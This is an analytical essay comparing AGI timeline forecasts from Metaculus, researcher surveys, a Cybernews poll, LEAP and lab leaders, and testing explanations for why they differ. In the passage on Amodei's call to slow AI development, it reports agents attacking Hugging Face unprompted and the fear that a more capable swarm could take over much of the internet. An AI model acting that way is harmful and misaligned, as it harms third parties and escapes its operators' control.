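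At the end of October 2025, the forecast put the chance of general AI by June 2045 at 75%, so the date for an 86% chance must be later. Adding the median wait of 3.36 years makes the median date for growth later than October 2048, which is 12 years after the simple sum. That removes two-thirds of the 18-year gap, and the extra time between 75% and 86% could remove the rest. The estimate assumes that a system meeting the general AI criteria would count as human-level AI, and that growth is equally likely to follow AGI whenever AGI arrives. A similar calculation in the contest essay, using the 2022 forecasts, reduced that year's gap from about 70 years to about 20.

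Metaculus's forecasts for the period after AGI are consistent with this. In October 2026, 35 forecasters expected world economic growth of about 7.4% five years after AGI, and they gave less than a 25% chance to growth above 12%. They put most of the probability on growth that is faster than today's but far below 30%.

Adding medians can also give the wrong answer even if growth always follows AGI. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

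| Future | AGI arrives | Wait for rapid growth | Rapid growth begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI that spreads slowly | 2030 | 20 years | 2050 |
| AGI at the median date | 2033 | 4 years | 2037 |
| Late AGI that spreads quickly | 2050 | 2 years | 2052 |

The median date for AGI is 2033 and the median wait from AGI to rapid growth is 4 years, which add up to 2037. But the possible dates for rapid growth are 2037, 2050 and 2052, so the median is 2050. A forecaster with these beliefs would give the answers that look inconsistent, even though the beliefs are consistent.

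### The higher threshold and the different forecasters

The two growth questions also have different thresholds, 25% and 30%, but this probably explains little of the gap. Growth could peak between the two, which would make the 30% date later, but even a much lower threshold gives a similar date. Metaculus's *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052, and it was still January 2053 in June 2026. Forecasters seem to expect either a sudden jump or no great change. A jump would meet the 6% and 30% criteria at almost the same time, since three years of 30% growth are enough to lift a ten-year average above 6%, even with no growth in the other seven.

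Differences in who answered each question are harder to rule out as an explanation. By February 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the general AI question, compared with 114 for the GDP question and 66 for the question about the wait. People interested in economics may be more likely to answer the GDP question, and they may be more sceptical about explosive growth. Forecasters don't have to give consistent answers across questions, and many answer only one.

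Forecasts of the same event can differ widely between groups of forecasters. Metaculus's *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* is about an economist's wager that world output will not jump by 30% in any year before 2043. In December 2024, 37 forecasters gave him an 84.4% chance of winning, which leaves less than 16% for the jump. But in about October 2025, the forecast on the GDP question was a 25% chance of the same kind of jump by December 2035, more than seven years before Caplan's deadline. In July 2025, the forecast for *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, on the prediction market Manifold, was a 45% chance before 2043. These forecasts are from different months, but opinions about growth are unlikely to have changed that much within a year.

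The GDP question's median has also been unstable. According to Metaculus, it fell from 2127 in February 2022 to March 2051 in October 2024, and it has since moved more than eight years later. Almost five years of that later shift came between about October 2025 and February 2026. The number of forecasters stayed at 114 during that period, so new forecasters can't explain the change.

The median date of 2059 for 30% growth conflicts more sharply with the forecast for the fastest growth in any year of this century. In June 2026, Metaculus's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* listed a median of 11.3% for that maximum, from 52 forecasters. Anyone who thinks 30% growth is more likely than not by 2059 should give a median maximum of at least 30%. The two forecasts were compatible in 2022, when the median maximum before 2100 was 12% and the median date for 30% growth was 2127.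 The date has since moved almost 70 years earlier, while the maximum has hardly changed. If the 52 forecasters are right, the median date for 30% growth is after 2100, and therefore also later than the researchers' median of 2098 for full automation.

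## Researcher polls and subgroups that give early dates

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and nearly half said that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years. Their dates are about as early as lab leaders' and far earlier than those in the AI Impacts surveys. But the poll defined AGI loosely, and its respondents may not be typical of the field.

Some groups in the large surveys, such as people who studied in Asia and people who specialise in AGI, also give earlier dates than other researchers, by about a decade or more. None of these groups gives dates that are clearly earlier than those on the forecasting platforms.

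### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran the poll online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech reports that the respondents had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for.

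| When AGI arrives | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Within two years (by October 2028) | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| In three to five years (by October 2031) | 19.4% | 66.0% |
| Never | 3.9% | |
| All other answers | 30.1% | |

The median respondent falls in the three-to-five-year band, where the running total passes 50%. In the same month, Metaculus's median for the general AI question was November 2030, which is in the same band, so the band alone doesn't show which forecast is earlier.

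The number of people in each band makes it fairly clear, though, that the median date is earlier than Metaculus's. The median of the 103 respondents is the 52nd-earliest. The first two rows of the table account for 48 people, so the median respondent is the fourth-earliest of the 20 in the three-to-five-year band. That person's date would be later than Metaculus's only if at least 17 of the 20 expected AGI in the last 11 months of the band. The median is more likely to be in 2029 or early 2030.

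The median could be even earlier if some of the 31 people in the last row said they didn't know. Leaving out eight such people would move it into the two-year band.

### How much depends on the definition

The Cybernews definition is much easier to meet than the AI Impacts one. A "wide range" of intellectual tasks could mean most office work or only the tasks that chatbots already do well, and a researcher who reads it the narrower way can reasonably say that AGI exists. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so hardly anyone could say that it exists.

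The Metaculus general AI question, which was still open in October 2026, also has stricter criteria than the Cybernews poll, including robotics. The 23 people who told Cybernews that AGI exists might therefore have given a later date under the Metaculus criteria. If all of them had chosen a date more than five years away, only 45 of the 103 respondents (43.7%) would have expected AGI by October 2031, and the poll's median would have been later than Metaculus's. If they had all chosen 2028, the poll's median would still have been earlier.

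Other answers suggest that some respondents interpreted the terms generously or didn't think about them for long. Although 23 people said AGI had already been reached, only 20 said current methods are sufficient to reach it. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, and about 6% of respondents said it exists too.

The weak AGI question is closer to the Cybernews question in one respect, because it has no robotics requirement. In October 2026, its median forecast was September 2027, probably a year or two earlier than the Cybernews median. That is the usual order, although the weak question's four tests may be easier than matching a well-trained person across many tasks.

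### Who answered the poll

About 66% of respondents said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. The sample is small, but if it were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% range for that share would be about 57% to 75%, so the median forecast would still be within five years.

It is much less certain that the sample resembles a random one. The press accounts of the poll don't report how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. By comparison, AI Impacts wrote individually to every eligible author it could contact for its 2023 survey, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would not be especially likely to respond. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders, and about 15% of those it contacted took part.

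Without such precautions, a poll can attract people who are unusually excited or worried about AI. The Cybernews respondents do seem more worried than those in the newest AI Impacts survey. About 55% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down or pause, while Portfolio reports that 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred a slower pace in December 2024. The questions differed, and researchers may have become more worried in the 22 months between the surveys. But if the poll did attract worried people, it may also have attracted people who expect AGI soon, because people worry more about a danger that seems close.

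Cybernews is also a news publisher and benefits from results that other outlets want to repeat, though that doesn't mean it altered any answers. The coverage wasn't mainly about AGI dates. For example, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* opens with the finding that nearly two-thirds of respondents thought a major risk to humanity within five years was plausible.

The poll is therefore an uncertain exception to the usual order. Some published researchers in it give dates as early as lab leaders do when AGI is loosely defined, but the poll can't establish how common such researchers are, or whether they would expect the Metaculus milestone earlier than the platform does.

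### Larger polls from 2025 and 2026

No larger poll from these two years supports such early dates. LEAP has the most comparable question, and its experts gave a conditional median of 2050 in spring 2026. LEAP defines AGI far more strictly than Cybernews does, so the two polls' dates could differ by 20 years even if their respondents largely agree about how fast AI is improving.

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, who found that current systems struggle with long-term planning and cannot learn continuously. Fortune reports that more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

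That result doesn't imply a late date for AGI, because the AAAI respondents could have expected a breakthrough soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it exists or will arrive within five years. These shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. Like Demis Hassabis, they think something important is missing and expect researchers to find it soon.

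### Researchers from Asia

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, found that respondents from Asia expected HLMI decades earlier than those from North America. The survey had only 352 respondents, so each regional group was small. It took place in 2016, four years before Metaculus's general AI question opened, so there is no matching platform forecast to compare with the Asian respondents' dates.

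The 2023 survey had almost eight times as many respondents, and the gap was 11 years. But the gap may have shrunk less than it seems, because the 2023 analysis compared people who took their first degree in Asia with everyone else, including Europeans.

Even with an 11-year gap between the two groups, the Asian group's date isn't earlier than Metaculus's. The date for all respondents has to fall between the two groups' dates, so the earlier group's date can be at most 11 years before it. If the gap was still 11 years in December 2024, when the overall date was 2042, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 2031 at the earliest. Two months later, Metaculus's median for general AI was April 2030. The Asian group's date would be as early as 2031 only if almost all respondents had studied outside Asia. If the respondents were split about evenly, it would be closer to 2036 or 2037.

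The surveys slightly under-represent this group. AI Impacts reports that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond in 2023 as the average invitee, and concludes that an unbiased survey would give an earlier date. The correction would be small, however. Suppose half of the people invited had studied in Asia. They would then make up 42% of respondents instead of 50%, and restoring the missing 8 percentage points would move the date by roughly:

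0.08 × 11 years = 0.9 years

Respondents from Asia can't explain the early dates in the Cybernews poll either. They were 27 of the 103 respondents (26.2%), while 43.7% came from Europe and 21.4% from North America. In total, 68 people said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years. Even if all 27 respondents from Asia said this, so did 41 of the other 76 (54%). Some of the people in Europe and North America may have studied in Asia, but the poll's definition of AGI and its recruitment are more likely explanations.

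### AGI specialists and other AI researchers

The clearest comparison between AGI specialists and other researchers comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about human-level machine intelligence in 2012 and 2013. The table shows each group's median year for three levels of probability, and the mean year for 50%.

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean for 50% |
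|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Highly cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

The AGI specialists' median date for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than those of the other groups, but the Greek group's date for a 10% chance was two years earlier than theirs. The specialists' mean date for a 50% chance was almost the same as that of the highly cited researchers, because a few specialists gave very late dates. The differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

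The specialists also influenced the survey's headline result. The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as the specialists' median and at least eight years earlier than any other group's. A survey with fewer people from AGI conferences would probably have reported a later date.

The AGI specialists' date of 2040 was more than 25 years away when they answered, which is not especially early by the standards of today's lab leaders. The survey is also too old to show whether people who work on AGI now differ from other researchers by the same amount.

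### Company researchers missing from the surveys

Researchers at the leading AI companies might be expected to give early dates. But according to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its survey reaches too few of them because their employers publish less and less in the venues where the team looks for people to invite. Researchers whose employers keep their work private may never be invited.

This is a different problem from people declining to answer. Industry researchers were also less likely to respond in 2023. The team could measure that by looking up the invitees' employers, but it can't do the same for people who were never on its list. Weighting the answers of the industry researchers who did respond wouldn't solve the problem either, since people at companies that still publish may think differently from those at companies that don't.

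There is little evidence on whether researchers' employers affect when they expect AGI. AI Impacts compared how industry and academic respondents to the 2023 survey rated the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. Both groups gave a median of at least 5%, but these estimates don't show when either group expects HLMI. LEAP, which recruits "key technical staff at frontier AI companies", found no consistent difference between its industry members and its other experts on early questions about AI progress.

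Industry researchers' views can be close to everyone else's, even on a question that directly affects their employers' business. In a survey reported by Tech Brew, 25% of people working in the AI industry wanted companies to be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. The academics surveyed agreed with the public.

It is possible to estimate how much the missing researchers could matter. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 25% chance by about 2032. Metaculus's median for general AI has been between 2030 and 2033 in most copies since early 2025, so the researchers would be roughly level with the platform if their chance by 2032 were 50%. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probabilities. Even if every missing company researcher were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2032, they would have to make up a third of the enlarged sample to raise the average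 that far:

(1/3 × 100%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 50%

If they made up a tenth of the sample, the chance by 2032 would rise only to 32.5%. The required share would be somewhat smaller in the newest survey, whose respondents gave earlier dates. But the staff of a few companies are unlikely to be close to a third of all AI researchers, and they are certainly not all sure of HLMI by 2032. Including them would probably move the surveys' date a few years earlier, but still leave it later than the platform's.

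Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the published dates too early rather than too late. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say which is larger.

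## What the exceptions show about each explanation

The seven explanations describe tendencies in groups, so one person who doesn't fit an explanation can't refute it, just as a smoker who lives to 95 doesn't show that smoking is harmless. An exception is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose 5% of lab leaders would give late dates if commercial incentives alone determined their forecasts, and 20% would if selection alone did. A late date from a randomly chosen leader would then be four times as likely under selection, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of selection to 80%.

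But LeCun is not a random example, because he is famous partly for disagreeing with his peers. A large enough field will usually have someone who does. The table applies the same invented percentages to 20 leaders who form their views independently.

| What we learn | Chance if incentives alone matter | Chance if selection alone matters | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader chosen at random gives a late date | 5% | 20% | Selection, 4 to 1 |
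| At least one of the 20 gives a late date | 64% | 99% | Selection, 1.5 to 1 |
| Exactly one of the 20 gives a late date | 38% | 6% | Incentives, 6.5 to 1 |

The result reverses in the last row because that row also includes the 19 leaders who gave early dates. An exception can therefore mislead us if we ignore the ordinary cases. We should also distrust an explanation that would fit any forecast, since fitting a particular forecast is no evidence for it.

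Several of the explanations can be true at once. What matters is how much of the order each can account for.

### Selection: interest in AI or forecasting skill

Comparing Samotsvety with the XPT superforecasters comes close to a natural experiment on selection. Both groups had excellent forecasting records, but Samotsvety's members had also chosen to spend their time on AI, and their median date was about 18 years earlier. Skill alone can't explain the difference, and its direction is what we would expect from selection.

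Some of the difference must have other causes. The two groups gave dates for different milestones, and ChatGPT came out between their forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that Samotsvety's dates were considerably earlier in 2023 than in 2022. Samotsvety's members were interested in AI in both years, so selection can't explain that change.

The comparison also doesn't separate interest in AI from knowledge of it. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI, and that some of the XPT superforecasters' predictions about computing power for training had already proved wrong. People interested in AI may give early dates because they were optimists to begin with, which would be a selection effect, or because they have learned something that others haven't. The XPT superforecasters spent months in discussion with AI specialists and mostly kept their late dates. This suggests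 selection rather than knowledge, but only if those discussions taught them a lot about AI.

By 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP no longer gave later dates than the experts. If the way forecasters entered a group determined their dates, the gap should have lasted. However, the XPT and LEAP may have attracted different superforecasters. The XPT covered nuclear weapons and biological risks as well as AI, while LEAP asks about AI every month for three years, which would put off people who find the subject dull. Selection could then explain both the original gap and its disappearance. But the superforecasters who answered LEAP's question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026 raised their ratings, so at least some of them changed their minds.

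Selection explains the gap between researchers and platforms better. AI Impacts invites people because they have published on AI, whether or not they care about AGI, while Metaculus forecasters choose to answer a question about it. The AGI conference attendees whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 also gave dates about a decade earlier than other AI researchers did. The Cybernews poll may have attracted a similar crowd.

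LeCun fits this explanation less well, since he has led AI research at two companies without expecting human-level AI soon. LEAP's industry members don't fit it well either, because they chose to work at AI companies but their forecasts didn't differ consistently from those of the other experts. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people who seek out questions about AGI tend to give earlier dates than people recruited for another reason. This could account for roughly a decade of the gap between forecasts, but nobody has measured how much of that decade is due to differences in knowledge.

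### Commercial incentives and the call for slower development

LeCun's scepticism about language models suits his present company, but he already held it at Meta, where it went against his employer's strategy. But he was also developing a rival approach there, so his reputation and research budget stood to gain if language models reached a limit. His forecasts weren't always very late either. Sarma and colleagues cite an October 2024 post in which he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, close to Metaculus's forecasts for general AI. LeCun's case is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that leaders don't simply say whatever helps their employer.

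Dario Amodei of Anthropic raises a different problem for the incentive explanation. In January 2026 he argued that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, which made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

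His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

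Amodei's request for a delay is evidence that he didn't predict early AGI only to attract customers and investors, but his proposal would hurt Anthropic's business less than it seems to. The company committed itself only to the outside evaluators, who don't slow anything down by themselves. The slowdown depends on other companies slowing down too, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

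Critics go further and say the plan would help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would restrain the company. If Anthropic paid them far less than its own staff, he argues, they would end up applying for jobs there, and if it paid them as much, they would depend on its money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such regulation would impose costs only established companies could afford. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The contract is a real expense for Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

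These replies explain why Amodei might want a slowdown, but they don't show that his early dates are false or that he doesn't believe them. They also make the incentive explanation hard to test. If promoting AI and warning about it both serve Anthropic, almost anything Amodei says will fit that explanation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings of the essay as anything from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plan that doesn't go nearly far enough.

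The explanation has two versions. In the first, leaders announce dates they don't believe. Jacob Coxon's testimony is evidence against this, and so is Karpf's judgment, which carries some weight because he is otherwise so critical of Amodei. In the second, leaders sincerely believe what it suits them to believe. Amodei's call and LeCun's record at Meta are at most weak evidence against this version.

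The changes in Amodei's dates are more informative. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts made since 2023 by 13 named people, Metaculus and FutureSearch, using roughly the same definition of AGI. Amodei's date moved later during 2025, as did those of Metaculus and the independent forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If fundraising alone determined Amodei's dates, there would be no reason for them to move in step with those of people who have nothing to sell.

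The same record can look worse for him, though. Sarma and colleagues quote him in 2024 as saying that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". In March 2025, Anthropic expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, and by January 2026 he was predicting Nobel-level AI in one to two years. Each time, the date was about one or two years away. A company that always needs investors to feel urgency would produce this pattern, but so would an honest forecaster who keeps expecting progress slightly too soon. "As early as 2026" is also an earliest date rather than a median, so the forecast may have slipped less than it seems.

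Demis Hassabis may provide a better test of the role of incentives. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* reports that he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on broader questions about AGI and its governance. If his next forecast is much later than the five to ten years he gave in January, incentives will look more important, especially if other forecasters' dates haven't changed.

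Incentives can explain only part of the order. They may lead lab leaders to give earlier dates or to state them more confidently. But most of the people who answer surveys and Metaculus questions aren't selling AI, so the gap between researchers and platforms must have another cause.

### Inside knowledge

Hassabis and Amodei provide the best test of the inside-knowledge explanation. In January 2026, when both ran laboratories with unreleased models, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, while Amodei expected Nobel-level AI within one or two. Hassabis's stricter definition may explain some of the difference, but access to frontier systems didn't lead the two men to the same forecast.

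LeCun is a weaker case because he probably hadn't seen the same evidence as his peers. At Meta he could learn about Meta's unreleased models, but presumably not OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and he probably sees less now that he has left. Someone who thinks inside knowledge explains the differences between forecasts could say that LeCun gives late dates because he lacks it.

More access might not have changed LeCun's mind, however. Sarma and colleagues say the central dispute is about whether larger models will keep improving and whether that improvement can lead to general intelligence. An unreleased model is good evidence about whether models are still improving, but much weaker evidence about whether language models can ever reach human-level intelligence, which LeCun denies. Sarma and colleagues think the most useful evidence will come from seeing whether models that cost $10 billion or more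 to train can handle unfamiliar problems.

Company staff don't give uniformly early forecasts either. For their study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues recruited 27 industry professionals, sampled at random from the research and engineering staff of companies that develop or use frontier models, and reported their answers together with those of 25 policy specialists. The middle half of this combined group gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a probability between 5% and 20%, far below what Amodei's dates imply. But the study's definition of rapid progress includes robots that can help in any home or factory. The policy specialists may also have lowered the numbers, so the study can't show what people with the best access believe.

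Working closely with AI can also mislead people about its effects. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools were 19% slower than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well speed programmers up, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with insiders' impressions, especially since companies hold the records outsiders would need to check them.

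If insiders know more, outsiders should reach the same view after a delay, and recent evidence suggests the delay is short. Amodei dated the latest acceleration to about the summer of 2026. Between late July and October, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved up by almost two years, to November 2030. Its forecasters may have been reacting more to public events than to insiders, but either way they caught up within months.

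Lab leaders see new models a few months early, which could explain a gap of a year or two between their forecasts and the platforms'. Early access can't easily explain the 12-year gap between researchers and Metaculus in the winter of 2024–25, because both groups could use the same released models and read the same news. The researchers probably also knew more about how the models worked.

### Forecasting habits

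The XPT superforecasters gave late dates for AGI and low forecasts for language-model tests, which fits the idea that skilled forecasters are slow to predict unprecedented events. The same caution worked better for hydrogen and carbon removal, where change was slow.

A habit that always makes forecasts late can't explain why the gap had disappeared by 2026, but starting from past rates of change can produce earlier dates as progress speeds up. In 2022, forecasters could look back on decades of overoptimistic predictions about AI. By 2026 they had also seen several years of fast progress, so anyone extrapolating from experience should have given an earlier date. On this view, superforecasters should revise their forecasts quickly where there is a clear trend and stay cautious elsewhere.

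Their recent answers are consistent with that. They expected faster progress than the experts did on software tasks, where METR's measurements show a trend. They were still more cautious than the experts about economic growth after rapid AI progress, where the historical record suggests slow change. The same habit may help explain why Metaculus forecasters expect AGI soon but don't expect a 30% jump in world output until 2059.

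Experts appear to extrapolate too. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the LEAP panel for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR's similar measure for 50% success had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% measure grew at the same rate until the end of December, it would reach:

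1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) = about 3.4 hours

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. We can't tell how they chose these numbers, but the expert and superforecaster medians are almost exactly what the long-run trend implies. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, the record was already close to both forecasts. So the superforecasters weren't unusually cautious here. Both groups seem to have given too little weight to signs that progress was speeding up.

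The experts may also have contributed to closing the gap. The XPT's AI specialists gave 2046 in 2022 and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, while the superforecasters went from 2060 to 2047. The experts' later date doesn't mean that anyone became more sceptical, because LEAP sets a stricter standard for intellectual work than the XPT did and its panel includes many economists and policy specialists. The superforecasters' date moved 13 years earlier despite the stricter standard, which suggests that they account for most of the change.

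Samotsvety's skilled forecasters were already giving early AGI dates in January 2023. Skill at forecasting therefore seems to make only some forecasters wait for a clear trend before giving early dates. Forecasting skill also doesn't explain why most AI researchers, who have no training in forecasting, give later dates than Metaculus.

### Different milestones

A stricter question can change a group's place in the order even if no one's views change. Metaculus forecasters give earlier dates than researchers for general AI but later dates for explosive economic growth. Published researchers' median dates range from about 2029, under Cybernews's loose definition of AGI, to 2098 for the automation of every occupation. LeCun and Hassabis both give later dates than many of their peers, partly because they define AGI more strictly.

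Findings by Karger and colleagues support this reading of the growth questions. The researchers separated disagreement about how fast AI would improve from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, and disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the differences between experts' long-run forecasts. A late date for explosive growth may therefore reflect a forecaster's view of the economy far more than their view of AI.

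Sarma and colleagues also argue that platforms need checkable criteria, which makes their targets narrower and easier to reach than the broad ones in surveys. If so, the usual order results partly from how platforms write questions. That is plausible for the weak AGI question, but less so for the general AI question, where the robotics requirement makes the target harder.

Differences in milestones can't explain every difference between forecasts, because forecasters still disagree when they answer the same question. The XPT's superforecasters and AI specialists were 14 years apart on one milestone. The LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, which is a much clearer target than AGI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave it a 60% chance, but according to Sarma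 and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. Alberto's essay already treats one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, as solved. If that solution holds up and AI did enough of the work, the higher forecasts were more accurate.

Sarma et al. make the stronger claim that substantial disagreement remains "even when definitions and information are held constant", and they support it by observing that colleagues who see the same data often reach different conclusions. The claim is probably true, but their review collected no new data and cites no experiment that gave people the same definition and information and then compared their dates. The XPT and LEAP come closest because they gave everyone the same questions, but they couldn't make everyone equally well informed.

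The claim is plausible because the review also identifies what such colleagues could disagree about. Two engineers at one company can share a definition of AGI and see the same test results. One may still expect larger models to become generally intelligent while the other thinks they need a new design, because the results don't rule out either view.

Differences in the milestones being forecast probably explain more of the apparent exceptions than any other factor. How much of the usual order they explain is still unknown, because nobody has asked researchers, platform forecasters and lab leaders the same question.

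### Question wording

The most striking evidence that wording matters is that the AI Impacts dates for all tasks and all occupations are decades apart. 80,000 Hours reports just as strange a gap at lower probabilities, with the 2023 respondents giving all tasks a 25% chance by about 2032 but all occupations only a 20% chance by 2079.

Sarma and colleagues make the gap look more reasonable than it is by describing HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is Müller and Bostrom's wording. AI Impacts set a far harder standard, much closer to automating every occupation.

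Jobs like the priesthood can't be the whole explanation, because 80,000 Hours reports a similar gap for a job that doesn't need a person. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Yet the same survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 of HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better than people, which would include AI research. Some of the discrepancy could come from comparing a median with an average, which a minority with very early dates can raise, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Many people seem to give a later date when they picture a whole job than when they think about tasks.

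The form of the question also affects the forecast. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities form gave an HLMI date about seven years earlier than the combined figure. That form is probably the fairer comparison with Metaculus, where forecasters also enter a spread of dates. If the difference was still seven years in December 2024, the researchers' date would move from 2042 to about 2035. Metaculus showed April 2030 in February 2025, so the form of the question might account for about seven of the 12 years between the two forecasts.

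Question wording can't explain the XPT gap, since both groups there answered identical questions. It also has little bearing on lab leaders' forecasts, which they mostly state in their own words.

### Age of the answers

Survey results go out of date, which seems to explain some of the exceptions. The XPT superforecasters made their forecast of 2060 before ChatGPT was released. The Cybernews poll is the newest survey of researchers and gives the earliest dates, though its loose definition of AGI is probably a bigger reason for this than its recency.

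The main evidence against this explanation comes from LEAP's experts, who answered in spring 2026 and still gave 2050, later than both the researchers' newest HLMI date and Metaculus's date for general AI. The age of the answers can't explain any of that difference, though LEAP's strict definition may explain much of it. In April 2026, LeCun was also still ruling out human-level AI within five years.

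Months of news may not change many minds. Of the LEAP participants who rated AI's likely impact in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a scale that runs up to 10. Another 15% raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Older forecasts also don't always give later dates than newer ones. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Metaculus's median for general AI moved seven months later overall, from April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2030 in October 2026. If researchers' views followed the same path, their date of 2042 would hardly have changed by October 2026. If their date kept moving earlier as quickly as it did between the previous two surveys, it would be about 2034. The age of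 their answers could therefore account for between zero and about eight of the 11 years that separate them from Metaculus.

At its upper limit, that would more than close the gap when added to the seven years that wording might explain. But both estimates assume that earlier differences continued unchanged, and the larger one also assumes that researchers ignored whatever made other forecasters more cautious in 2025.

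New surveys might never catch up if people tend to place AGI a fixed number of years away. Sarma and colleagues report that past forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, though the data behind this are limited. Some recent forecasts fit this pattern. The XPT's AI specialists in 2022, the AI Impacts respondents in 2023 and LEAP's experts in 2026 all gave dates 24 years away. They were different people dating different milestones, so the match may be a coincidence. The newest AI Impacts date was only about 17 years ahead, and its dates from 2016 and 2022 were much more than 25 years ahead.

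### How each explanation fits the cases

The table shows each explanation on its own. "Strains" means a case would be surprising if only that explanation mattered. "Silent" means the explanation makes the case neither more nor less likely. The cases differ in reliability, so counting the marks wouldn't show which explanation is best.

| Case | Selection | Incentives | Inside knowledge | Forecasting habits | Milestones | Wording | Age |
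|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's late dates | Strains | Strains | Silent | Silent | Fits | Silent | Strains |
| Hassabis's five to ten years | Silent | Silent | Strains | Silent | Fits | Silent | Silent |
| XPT superforecasters later than AI specialists, 2022 | Fits | Silent | Silent | Fits | Strains | Strains | Strains |
| Samotsvety's early dates, 2023 | Fits | Silent | Silent | Strains | Silent | Silent | Fits |
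| LEAP superforecasters no longer later than experts, 2026 | Strains | Silent | Silent | Strains | Silent | Silent | Fits |
| LEAP experts' date of 2050, given in 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fits | Silent | Strains |
| Metaculus's late dates for explosive growth | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fits | Fits | Silent | Silent |
| Cybernews poll's early dates, 2026 | Fits | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fits | Silent | Fits |
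| Researchers' dates for all tasks and all occupations, decades apart | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Strains | Fits | Silent |
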